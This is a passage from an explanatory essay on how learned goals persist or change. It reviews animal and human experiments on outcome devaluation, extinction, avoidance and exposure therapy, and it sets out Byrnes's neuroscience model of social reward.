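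The workman is a harder case, because he does careful work that nobody will praise and that may lose him money. Allport would say that the motive now sustains itself. Byrnes has to find an immediate reward, and it is easy to suggest one, such as satisfaction at a clean joint, relief that nothing is crooked, or the imagined approval of the man who taught him. But most things that people do willingly for years bring some pleasant reaction within a second, so his rule excludes very little unless someone can specify in advance which reactions count and then check whether they occur.

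## How can one tell whether a goal is still held as a means?

One way to find out why the woman picks up coins would be to put her off bread and see whether she still picks them up. Psychologists run this kind of test on animals and call it *outcome devaluation*. They make an animal stop wanting what its action leads to, then check whether it keeps doing it.

In the usual version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets unappealing to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by injecting it with lithium chloride after it eats them, which makes it sick. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever, which it can still press but which no longer delivers food.

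If the rat now presses less than one that still likes the pellets, it must have learned that the lever leads to those pellets, and its pressing must depend on what they are worth to it now. Psychologists call such an action *goal-directed*, and it is a means in the ordinary sense. If the rat presses as much as ever, they usually call the pressing a habit. But a stored value for pressing would also keep the rat pressing, because nothing has happened at the lever to change that value.

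The experimenter withholds the food because a rat that pressed and got a disgusting pellet could learn on the spot to stop. After sucrose pellets had made them ill, rats in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) pressed as much as healthy rats while no pellets came, but less than healthy rats once pellets arrived. If the researchers had tested them only with food, the pressing would have looked goal-directed.

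### What lever presses depend on

A rat that has recently been ill might press a lever less for any food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by giving every rat two foods, one earned by pressing and the other delivered regardless of what the rat did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other group an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, but the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less, which shows that they had connected the lever with that particular food.

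In 1982 Adams reported an experiment comparing rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After he made them dislike the food, the less practised rats pressed less, while the others pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. This result is the origin of the textbook account that an action begins as a means and becomes a habit through repetition.

Repetition does not always have this effect, even in rats. Rescorla and Colwill reported a contrary finding in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985). Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, found that rats that had practised a sequence of actions for 60 days were as goal-directed, on an overall measure, as rats that had practised for 20. The reward schedule also matters. Rats form habits faster when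 food becomes available after unpredictable intervals than when every lever press has some chance of producing food. On the interval schedule, pressing faster brings hardly any extra food, so the rat gets little evidence that the food depends on what it does.

Goal-directed rats do not always respond to a change in the food's value straight away, either. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sugar water in a single session and then made them ill. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again between the illness and the test. Apparently they had to discover that they now found it disgusting. Similarly, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry did not detectably reduce their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry.

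Robert Rescorla, by contrast, found that rats did not need a second tasting. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single bout of illness, they did less of whichever action had produced the food they ate before getting sick. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) attributes the difference to how close an action is to the food. In the earlier Cambridge experiments, the rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, and they pushed the panel less even without a second tasting. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last thing his rats did before they ate.

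In one experiment, sixteen rats had to perform two actions in order, a lever press and a chain pull, to get sugar water. Half did them in one order and half in the other. The experimenters then made eight rats ill straight after the session and the other eight ill six hours later, too late for them to link the illness to the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats that had been made ill straight after the session did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but made no difference to the second.

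The woman with the coin is also several steps away from eating. If she behaves like the rats, after a bad loaf she might turn away at the bakery door but still pick up coins until she tries the bread again and finds it disgusting.

### Does practice turn people's actions into habits?

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) adapted the rat procedure for people in a brain scanner. Thirty-two volunteers who had not eaten for at least six hours pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and corn chips to eat afterwards. An abstract pattern on the screen showed which snack they could earn. Half the volunteers trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the rest for twelve sessions over three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the scanner for three minutes, when pressing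 earned nothing.

People who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were sick of, while those who had trained for three days pressed about equally for both. In the scans, the rear of the putamen also responded more strongly to the patterns as training went on, which fits work in rats that links a corresponding region to habits.

The finding was important because nobody else had shown that practice makes people's behaviour insensitive to its outcome. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, failed to produce the effect in five attempts. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, after either 2 or 33 practice trials with each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it was safe. Correct pedal presses for that wrist fell by 74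 percentage points on average, against 2 points for the wrist still connected. The extra training made no significant difference.

A version with unpleasant noises compared 4, 48 and 96 practice trials for each signal. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance, but they did not follow the amount of practice. If anything, the people with the most practice adjusted better than the middle group. Another experiment used coins with symbols on them, and a "stock market crash" made some of the coins take points away. Responses that people had practised 160 times were no harder to hold back than those they had practised 32 times. The remaining two experiments repeated the snack task.

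A study by Pool and colleagues at several laboratories, and another by Gera and colleagues that again used a scanner, also found no effect of longer training. In both studies, however, most participants did not cut down on the unwanted snack even after one day of training. Both groups proposed that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days of practice add little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings on the spot, so they could earn chips for later. They may also have pressed because they were bored or wanted to do well. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would reduce the payment. Among 107 students, training again made no difference,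 but this time most stopped pressing for the picture that cost them money. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. In the data from the two earlier studies, people were also more likely to keep pressing if eating the snack had put them off it less.

This is good evidence that a person can fail the test without having a habit. Practice may still affect people, though, because anyone who hears that gold now costs money can override a habit if they have time to think. Other researchers have therefore given people less time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes volunteers who had to switch between two sets of learned responses. The more they had practised one set, the more they favoured it when they answered within about half a second to a second. The bias had mostly gone when they took around three seconds.

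Researchers have also tried longer and more natural training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) attributes the failures partly to short, crowded laboratory sessions and reports more success with training on a phone app. But researchers still have no agreed measure of habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) discusses two measures, one based on mistakes and the other on slower switching, that did not correlate when the same people took both tests. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and did not detect an effect of training either.

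Practice probably does give people habits, but in the laboratory these mostly appear as a pull of a second or two towards the old response. That could explain why someone reaches for where a light switch used to be, but it doesn't explain well why someone spends thirty years getting rich.

### Rats that wanted salt they had only ever hated

The experiments so far made a good thing bad, but Robinson and Berridge (2013) did the reverse in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*. They squirted salt water, three times as salty as the ocean, into rats' mouths through a small tube. Just before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The levers only signaled what was coming, so the rats did not have to press them.

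After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They had never been short of salt. One night, the experimenters injected them with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of severe sodium shortage. The next day, the levers came out again, with no salt or sugar.

The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the shortage had not simply made them restless or more drawn to levers in general.

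Later that day the experimenters squirted the salt water again, and the rats licked their lips and paws as they would for sugar. They showed these signs of liking 40 times as often as on any previous day. But tasting the salt and liking it did not make the lever more attractive, which suggests that the rats had nothing left to learn about it.

Once the rats recovered their sodium balance, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the very strong solution in the meantime. This reversal is harder to interpret than the first-trial result, because the rats could drink a weaker salt solution while they recovered.

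A stored value cannot explain that first trial. If the disgusting taste has a reward of −1, the lever's value is close to −1 after 50 pairings, and in temporal-difference learning only a prediction error can change it. Neither the lever nor the salt appeared between the last training session and the test, so there was no error. The value should still have been about −1, and the rats should have backed away. If the salt is now worth +1 and the learning rate is 0.5, one tasting would produce an error of 2 and raise the lever's value to 0, and a second would raise it to 0.5. The rats would therefore have become attracted to the lever over several tastings, but they approached it before tasting the salt again.

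Storing separate values for separate bodily states, such as "lever when well" and "lever when short of salt", does not help. The rats had never been short of salt, so the second value would still be at its starting point of 0, or would include some of the dislike from the first. Wolfe's chimpanzees, by contrast, had been both hungry and thirsty many times, so they could have learned what each chip was worth in each state.

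Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's pull at each encounter by combining the animal's current bodily state with what it has learned about the cue. They call this pull *incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered desire. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that hunger changes the attraction of food cues as it does the attraction of food. Bodily state must be able to change the sign of the learned value as well as its size, because multiplying the lever's −1 by any positive number still gives a negative value.

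Others would say that the rat had learned that this lever signals salt, and then evaluated what salt was worth to it now. The rat had no memory of enjoying strong salt, so something innate must have supplied the new value. In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem supplies it by treating a learned prediction of salt as good when the body is short of salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) starts instead from a drive that grows as the body moves away from balance, so salt is rewarding when it brings the body closer to balance.

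The experiment does not distinguish between these accounts. In all of them, the rat learns what the lever predicts, and an innate system determines how good that outcome is at the moment.

It is less clear which parts of the brain do this. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge stained for Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active cells. The lever and the shortage together raised Fos in the nucleus accumbens far more than the shortage alone did. They take this as a sign that the dopamine system and its targets are responsible. However, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens left rats' appetite for salt intact. The two findings can both be true, because that experiment tested salt itself and not a cue for it. But Fos staining alone does not show that the region is necessary.

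Robinson and Berridge also concede that their rats had already learned to approach the sugar lever, which may have helped them find another lever attractive. Older experiments make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes rats that had drunk salty liquid that also tasted sour or bitter. When they first became short of sodium, they sought out the sour or bitter liquid, even without any salt in it.

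### When the cue itself attracts

Oddly, the salt-deprived rats nibbled the lever even though there was no salt on it. Many rats do the same when the reward is food. If a lever slides out shortly before a pellet drops into a dish, some rats, called *sign-trackers*, run to the lever and gnaw it until the pellet arrives, even though the pellet comes whatever they do. Others, called *goal-trackers*, go to the dish and wait.

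Both kinds of rat have learned that the lever means food, since both come to react to it. In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues reported that the burst of dopamine moved from the food to the lever over several days of training in sign-trackers, as in Schultz's monkeys, but not in goal-trackers. They also found that drugs that blocked dopamine prevented rats from learning to approach the lever but not from learning to approach the dish. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) argues from this pattern that dopamine makes a cue attractive and does not merely register a prediction error, since goal-trackers should show the same shift if they have learned the same prediction.

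The division is probably not so neat. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) reports that one type of dopamine receptor, D1, was needed for learning both responses, and that only another type, D2, affected them differently. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014) reproduces many of the results with a model in which every rat has two learning systems, and rats differ in how much they rely on each.

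Sign-tracking shows that a cue such as a lever can become attractive as an object, beyond the information it gives about food. The Brelands' raccoon, which could not let go of its coins, may have felt a similar attraction. But this attraction does not make the lever an end in the full sense, because it can still depend on what the lever predicts. Some researchers have found that sign-trackers keep gnawing the lever after the food has become unpleasant. Others have found that they lose interest, provided they learned to dislike the food in the place where they are tested. In the salt experiment, rats that had been goal-trackers with food pellets approached the salt lever as readily as the sign-trackers did, so a strong attraction to a cue can still respond quickly to the body's needs.

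### From levers to ambitions

These experiments suggest that cues and actions closer to the innate signal adjust sooner when the body's needs change. A cue that directly predicts food or salt can become more or less attractive immediately, and the last action before eating can change just as quickly. Earlier actions often stay the same until the animal has tried the outcome in its new state. A heavily practised response can persist for a while even after the outcome's new value is known, at least in rats and in people who have to answer quickly.

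Most ambitions come many steps before the reward they lead to. Suppose a woman wants a promotion because she wants her colleagues to admire her, and then she stops caring about admiration. By analogy with the rats, she would keep working for the promotion until she received some admiration and noticed that it did nothing for her. This is plausible, and many people could give an example, but nobody has tested it. People can also foresee the disappointment and change course, which rats probably cannot do.

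It would be hard to test, because the experimenter has to know which outcome to devalue. A rat in a bare box presses for pellets, but someone who wants a promotion for the admiration may also want the money, the more interesting work or a reason to stay late. If she keeps pursuing it after she stops caring about admiration, any of these might explain why. Even the snack experiments, with only two kinds of food and a button, had this problem. There is also no quick way to make a person permanently indifferent to admiration, whereas a single injection can put a rat off sugar.

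Her persistence would not make the ambition a habit, either. A habit is a well-practised response to a cue, but if she loses her job and then retrains or looks for another firm with better prospects, she is choosing new actions because of where they lead. The promotion, or something close to it, is still her goal, though what keeps it valuable to her remains an open question.

Even the logic of the test is doubtful for moral values. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants has failed to adjust, but a man who keeps telling the truth after honesty has stopped bringing him any satisfaction may think he was never being honest for the satisfaction.

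## What happens to a learned goal when the innate signal stops?

Suppose the woman who wants a promotion writes careful reports because her colleagues used to admire them. She moves to a new team, where nobody comments on her work. Whether she keeps caring about careful reports depends on how her brain updates their learned value when nobody comments. There are at least three possible rules. Suppose the learned value of a careful report starts at 1 and the learning rate α is 0.1.

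Under the first rule, silence counts as a reward of 0. The first unnoticed report gives an error of −1, which lowers the value from 1 to 0.9. Each further unnoticed report lowers the remaining value by a tenth, so after 20 reports the value is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

Under the second rule, the brain updates the value only when a ground-truth signal arrives, so the value is still 1 after 20 or even 2,000 silent reports.

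Under the third rule, the brain updates every time, but when no signal arrives it uses its own estimate as the correct answer. The error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the value again stays at 1.

The second and third rules look better if her new colleagues secretly admire the reports. But if they don't care about the reports at all, the correct value is 0. Say she sees a genuine reaction to only one report in 50, and each reaction removes a tenth of the remaining error. Six reactions leave 0.53 of the error and seven leave 0.48, so halving it takes seven reactions, or about 350 reports, compared with seven reports under the first rule. At one report per working day, 350 reports take roughly sixteen months.

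It would have been right by luck, though, because silence matched the truth. If her colleagues admire every report but mention it only once in 50 times, the first rule lowers the value towards 0.02, her average reward per report.

So ignoring silence preserves good values and bad ones equally. A higher learning rate doesn't solve this. With α at 0.5, one grounded encounter would halve the error, but one reaction from a colleague in a bad mood would also halve a value that had taken years to build. If people, like the mice, learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, she would learn more from each rare reaction than this calculation assumes, and 350 would be too high.

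### Extinction hides what the animal learned

When an experimenter stops delivering the food or shock that used to follow a cue, animals usually stop responding to the cue. Psychologists call this *extinction*. A rat that freezes at a tone will go back to what it was doing after enough tones without shocks. This seems to follow the first rule.

But the old value remains, although the first rule implies that it has gone. *The computational nature of memory modification* lists three ways to bring the response back without pairing the tone with a shock again. The experimenter can wait (*spontaneous recovery*), give the animal a shock without the tone (*reinstatement*), or return it to the place where it first learned to fear the tone (*renewal*).

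The psychologist Mark Bouton explains the three effects by proposing that extinction creates a second memory, which competes with the first. In the example above, the original value stays at 1, and the animal learns an opposing value of −0.88 that applies mainly in the room where the rewards stopped, so the total there is 0.12. Elsewhere the opposing value may not apply, in which case the total returns to 1.

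The same thing happens with rewards. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats learned that a cue predicted sugar or alcohol, and then stopped responding to it in a different place where neither came. They responded again when the experimenters returned them to the original place. Moving them to a third, unfamiliar place was much less effective, and only some of them responded there. Leaving the place where the rewards stopped is therefore not always enough to bring the response back.

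The cause of spontaneous recovery is less clear. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes that the place where extinction happened suppresses fear, and that this suppression decays over time. If so, waiting should bring back less fear in an animal tested elsewhere. The researchers knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

The innate circuitry also affects extinction. *Control of fear extinction by hypothalamic melanin-concentrating hormone–expressing neurons* reports that certain cells in the mouse hypothalamus become active while the animal learns to fear a cue, and that without this activity the mouse later shows too much fear and has trouble losing it. This fits poorly with a simple version of the two-part model, in which the hypothalamus only supplies the signals and the learning happens elsewhere.

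If ambitions behave like the rats' responses, the woman may stop caring about careful reports in her new team, but care about them again when she visits her old office.

### Why occasional reward makes behaviour last

In 1939 the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys taught people to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air to the eye. One group got the puff after every light, and a second group got it after a random half of them. When the puffs stopped, the second group kept blinking at the light longer. Experimenters have since found the same pattern with food rewards and in several other species.

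The first rule predicts the opposite. An outcome that comes every time gives a value of 1, and an outcome that comes half the time gives one that fluctuates around 0.5. If the response stops once the value falls below 0.1, the first group should stop after 22 blanks and the second after 16.

One explanation is that people and animals are partly judging whether the situation has changed. After an unbroken run of puffs, a single light without a puff is surprising. But if a puff follows the light only half the time, five lights in a row will come without a puff about once in 32 attempts by chance, so such a run is weak evidence of a change. It could also be true, as the psychologist John Capaldi suggested, that animals on an irregular schedule learn that failures often come just before a reward, so that failure becomes a cue to keep trying.

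Either way, rare reward can protect a goal even if the brain has no special rule for handling missing rewards. Suppose praise used to follow one in 50 of the woman's reports, at random. Even if nothing had changed, there would be a 36 per cent chance that 50 reports in a row would earn no praise. She would have to write 149 reports before the chance of getting no praise for any of them fell below 5 per cent. An onlooker might think she no longer needed praise, when she just had too little evidence that it had stopped.

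### The dogs that kept jumping

A learned goal can persist after the innate signal stops if the learner's own behaviour prevents it from finding out. Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published the best-known example in 1953. Their dogs learned to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had come before a shock. The experimenters then turned the shock off for good and kept sounding the buzzer. This normally reduces fear, but the dogs went on jumping long afterwards. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews attempts to explain this result.

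Learning theorists already had trouble explaining why an animal would learn to avoid anything. They held that behaviour is strengthened by what follows it, but after a successful jump, the dog simply doesn't get a shock. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, point out that shocks are absent nearly all the time. Their absence doesn't strengthen most of the other things a dog does. The 1953 experiment added a second problem, because the dogs kept jumping when the theory implied they should stop once there was nothing left to avoid.

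Orval Mowrer's *two-factor theory* addresses the first problem. The dog first learns to fear the buzzer. Jumping then takes the dog away from the buzzer or turns the buzzer off, so the dog's fear drops, and the relief strengthens the jump. In temporal-difference terms, the buzzer has a value of −1 and the far side of the barrier has a value of 0. With no discounting, the jump therefore produces an error of 0 − (−1) = +1, even though the dog receives no reward.

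The theory does less well on the second problem, which is why the dogs kept jumping after the shock was turned off. With the shock off, the buzzer leads only to safety, so its value should climb back towards 0, reaching −0.12 after 20 jumps. Mowrer thought that fear drove the jumping, so the dogs should have stopped as their fear faded. Krypotos and colleagues treat their persistence as one of the strongest objections to his theory. They add that animals can learn to avoid shocks even when jumping does not turn off the warning, and that rats learn to avoid shocks that come at regular intervals without warning.

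Lloyd and Dayan describe a modern version that can answer part of this. One learner, the *critic*, estimates how good or bad a situation is, and another, the *actor*, uses the critic's errors to learn what to do. While the buzzer's value climbs from −1 to 0, every error is positive, and after that the errors are close to zero. The actor never gets a negative error after a jump, so it never learns to stop, and the dog would end up jumping calmly, out of habit.

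But Lloyd and Dayan also cite experiments in which rats received shocks together with morphine or another painkiller, and afterwards worked less to avoid shocks. This reverses the devaluation test from the previous section, and suggests that at least some avoidance still depends on how bad the animal expects the shock to be.

Martin Seligman and James Johnston's *expectancy* explanation fits this better. Their dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps, and it prefers no shock. Each jump confirms the second expectation and leaves the first untested. In terms of the reports, jumping keeps every encounter from being grounded, so hearing the buzzer more times will not correct the first expectation.

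Stopping the animal from jumping lets it discover that no shock comes. This method, called *response prevention*, reduces avoidance afterwards, but the dogs' fear came back when experimenters blocked the jump. Seligman and Johnston's theory did not explain this because it left the relation between fear and expectation largely unspecified. Peter Lovibond later proposed that expecting a shock produces the fear, so a dog is calm when it knows it can jump and afraid when the exit is blocked.

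On the *safety-signal* account, the innate system never really stops signaling. The far side of the barrier, or just the feeling of having jumped, accompanies the absence of shock so reliably that it becomes rewarding. *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* describes an experiment in which Fernando and colleagues taught rats to avoid shocks by pressing either of two levers. The rats then chose between the levers, only one of which now produced a five-second sound they had learned to associate with safety. They pressed that lever more, even in a test without shocks. In other experiments that Lloyd and Dayan review, a warning cue raised dopamine in part of the nucleus accumbens on trials when the animal went on to avoid the shock, and lowered it when the animal failed.

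This is good evidence that safety can act as a reward, but it doesn't by itself explain why the reward lasts. Safety is attractive by comparison with danger, so the far side of the box would lose its appeal if the dog stopped believing in the danger. The dog keeps believing in it because it never tests that belief. The theories are therefore more compatible than their history suggests. Relief and safety can explain why the dog learns to jump, and the missing test can explain why it doesn't find out that jumping is pointless.

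Failing to act can have the same effect. Dogs that have received inescapable shocks often make little effort to escape later shocks, even when they can. Lloyd and Dayan explain this as too little exploration, since an animal that doesn't try to escape never discovers that it can.

### When a reaction confirms itself

Byrnes describes how a learned reaction can survive even when the person doesn't run away. For example, one man's short-term predictor sets off disgust at the thought of oysters.

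The Steering Subsystem can override the predictor's forecast, just as it can override a stored value. When it instead accepts the forecast and produces the reaction, Byrnes calls this *defer-to-predictor mode*. The disgust then matches the forecast that caused it, so the predictor learns nothing. This is the third rule from the start of the section.

Byrnes thinks the brain needs to rely on its own forecasts when an innate signal is absent. Someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater gets no warmth from the stairs. If the lack of warmth counted as a reward of 0, she might turn round halfway. Because her brainstem accepts the forecast that the plan is good, she keeps going for the thirty seconds until she can put on the sweater and test the forecast.

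Overrides correct the predictor and can push it up or down. In Byrnes's example, a predictor controls digestive enzymes. If the animal starts eating without enough enzymes, an innate circuit turns production up. If the animal has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come, the circuit turns production down. The predictor settles where the two kinds of correction balance. Because of the second kind, the absence of a signal can eventually count as evidence in Byrnes's model, if an innate circuit has a rule about how long to wait.

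Learning can also continue between overrides if the situation changes. If the woman is halfway up the stairs and remembers that the sweater is in the wash, her forecast drops, and under the third rule the new forecast corrects the one she had a moment earlier. Under the second rule, she would learn nothing until she reached the empty drawer. A forecast is stuck only if the person keeps having much the same thought and nothing overrides it.

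In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes applies this to a fear of spiders. If the mere thought of a spider sets off strong bodily arousal, the brain has no signal to correct that reaction when the spider is a harmless garden spider, and the fear may last through thousands of encounters. He thinks something similar protects compassion, since people would update some of their social feelings only when other people are present.

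He links the spider example to what the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called a *trapped prior* in 2021. A prior is what someone believes before new evidence arrives. In Alexander's account, perception combines sensory evidence with what a person already expects. Someone with a severe fear of dogs may therefore see a friendly pounce as a lunge, and may remember an hour with a placid Rottweiler as terrifying, so the encounter adds to the fear.

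In Byrnes's account, the fear stays the same because the brain learns nothing from the encounter. Alexander describes a different mechanism, in which the brain can learn the wrong lesson from the encounter, so the fear grows.

Alexander's version depends on how much of the evidence gets through. Suppose a person's expectation of danger starts at 1, the dog is harmless, and her perception is weighted 90 per cent towards her expectation and 10 per cent towards the evidence from the dog. Her first perceived danger is 0.9, so the error is −0.1, and with α at 0.1 the expectation falls to 0.99. The expectation would take 69 harmless encounters to halve, compared with seven if she perceived the dog accurately. The fear fades very slowly, but it would be trapped only if none of the evidence got through, or if the misery of each encounter counted as fresh evidence against dogs. Alexander concedes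 something like this, saying that such beliefs are probably stuck only relative to the amount of evidence an ordinary person meets.

### What exposure therapy shows

Exposure therapy tests these ideas by making people face what they fear while nothing bad happens. Byrnes gives the example of the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights when he was at school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until he stopped being afraid. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, and then the fear suddenly went away. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit in the brainstem eventually overrode the alarm, because the alarm was using energy while nothing was happening, and that the override corrected the predictors. He calls this "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he believes it.

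In 2008, Kate Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues combined 33 randomised trials of treatments for specific phobias. They found that exposure did much better than no treatment, and better than placebo treatments and other kinds of therapy. Several sessions were only slightly better than one, so a phobia that has lasted for decades can often improve a great deal within hours. This rules out any version of the theory in which harmless encounters can never correct a phobia.

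Alexander would reply that the encounters have to be gentle. He says that *flooding*, in which the patient faces the worst case from the start, never really worked and could leave people more afraid. The trials don't support this. When Michael Gelder and colleagues compared flooding with a gradual treatment in phobic patients in the early 1970s, both did better than a control treatment, and neither was clearly better than the other. If terror reliably kept patients from taking in evidence that they were safe, flooding should have failed. Gradual exposure may still be the sensible choice, because more people will agree to it.

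If sudden calm corrects the predictors, as Byrnes's account of the ladder holds, people who leave while still terrified should learn little. But Krypotos and colleagues cite two studies in which patients improved by similar amounts whether their fear was high or low when they ended exposure. Byrnes could say that smaller overrides happen throughout the session, or that the correction comes afterwards, when the patient is calm and remembers the experience. Either might be true, but each makes the theory harder to test. The expectancy explanation fits these results more easily, because a patient can notice, while still shaking, that she did not fall off the ladder.

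It also explains why ordinary life often fails to cure a phobia. Most people who fear dogs cross the road to avoid them, so, like Solomon's dogs, they don't find out what would happen if they stayed. Others face the situation but bring some protection. Krypotos and colleagues give the example of a nervous flyer who can board a plane only with anti-anxiety pills in his pocket. He may fly for years without a panic attack and credit the pills. Self-confirming reactions may still explain why some people face their fear without protection and stay afraid, but the trials suggest such reactions aren't the usual reason fears last.

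Successful treatment doesn't seem to erase the fear either. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* attributes relapse after exposure therapy to the same effects that bring back extinguished responses in animals. A patient who can hold a spider in the clinic may panic when she finds one in her bath, because what she learned is tied to the clinic. In Byrnes's account of the ladder, Burns's predictors are permanently rewritten, which is too simple for a case like hers. Byrnes's model could still explain it, since its predictors take the surroundings into account. They could learn a new response for the clinic and keep the old one for the bathroom, where her fear would still need treatment.

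## How can the brain reward approval when it has no sensor for it?

Suppose a woman learned to value writing careful reports because her colleagues admired her for them. Their admiration then worked as a ground-truth signal, as pain does for a child who touches a hot stove. But the skin has nerve endings for pain, and the body has no similar sensor for admiration.

A worker learns that her manager admires her from a smile, a remark in the corridor or a forwarded email. Her cortex has to combine these clues. If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes assumes, genes cannot attach a reward in advance to its pattern for "he admires me", just as they cannot wire an escape circuit to a neuron in the visual cortex. Byrnes calls this the *symbol-grounding problem*. Innate circuits have to respond to the right learned concepts without labels to identify them.

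Byrnes illustrates the problem in the 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you are cute feels very different from hearing that Fang does. Genes help determine which areas of the cortex handle sound and which handle vision, but that doesn't explain the difference in feeling, because both pieces of news arrive as speech and involve much the same kinds of knowledge.

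An evolutionary psychologist who believes in innate concepts could say that the concept of esteem is one of them, but would then have to explain how genes build it.

### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes's solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, the way humans walk and soft touch. They respond to simple patterns, such as arrangements of blobs, so they make mistakes. He thinks they all switch on a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A short-term predictor can also switch the flag on when a person is only thinking about someone else.

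He is confident about the detectors, because nearly all animals have innate ways of behaving towards their own kind, such as mating, fighting and caring for young. The flag is hypothetical, and his best guess is that it is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for it by finding the face detector and tracing where its signals go.

The brain has to learn from these encounters selectively. Suppose the woman is daydreaming about a holiday when her manager walks in looking angry. If a predictor connected her alarm with whatever was in her mind, she would start to feel uneasy about holidays. Byrnes proposes that a reflex turns her eyes and attention to the manager, and that the predictor learns only while she is attending to what is in front of her, so she learns to feel tense at the sight of him. When she pictures him that evening, the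 predictor can make her tense again, but it doesn't learn from what she imagines.

This predictor forecasts how the manager will make *her* feel. To respond to *his* feelings, she needs a second predictor, which learns from her own body to connect her conscious sense of being pleased with the innate state of pleasure. In her own case the two nearly always occur together, but the connection matters because it turns a learned pattern into a signal that innate circuits can use. The second predictor learns only while she is attending to her own bodily feelings.

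Now the manager looks up from her report, and he smiles. The flag comes on, and her attention to her own body lapses for a fraction of a second. The areas of her cortex that model feelings no longer have to match what her body is doing, so they settle on whatever fits the rest of her thoughts. Those thoughts are about a smiling man, so the areas represent pleasure, and the predictor that learned from her own pleasure responds. Because the flag is on at the same time, the Steering Subsystem can treat the pleasure as someone else's.

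The predictor must not learn during the lapse. If it did, it would forecast pleasure while her own body showed none, and the error would lower the forecast. At a learning rate of 0.1, seven smiles would more than halve her response to other people's pleasure.

Byrnes calls the result a "transient empathetic simulation", but warns that the name may be too grand, because she needs only a learned association between how the manager looks and a feeling. She doesn't have to imagine being him. The simulation also conveys only feelings to the Steering Subsystem. If she pictures him looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use that information, because it has no innate signal for saxophones. It also can't respond directly to his judgement that she is competent, only to the pleasure that seems to go with that judgement.

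The lapse is the hardest step to check. Byrnes argues that people overlook such short gaps in attention, both at the time and afterwards. If he is right, nobody can confirm the lapse by introspection. Nobody has yet identified it in the brain either.

### How one circuit could produce sympathy and a wish to be liked

Another person's pleasure isn't always welcome. Byrnes therefore adds an innate setting that runs from friend to enemy, and he scales the response by bodily arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A simplified formula for his proposal is:

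reward = arousal × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

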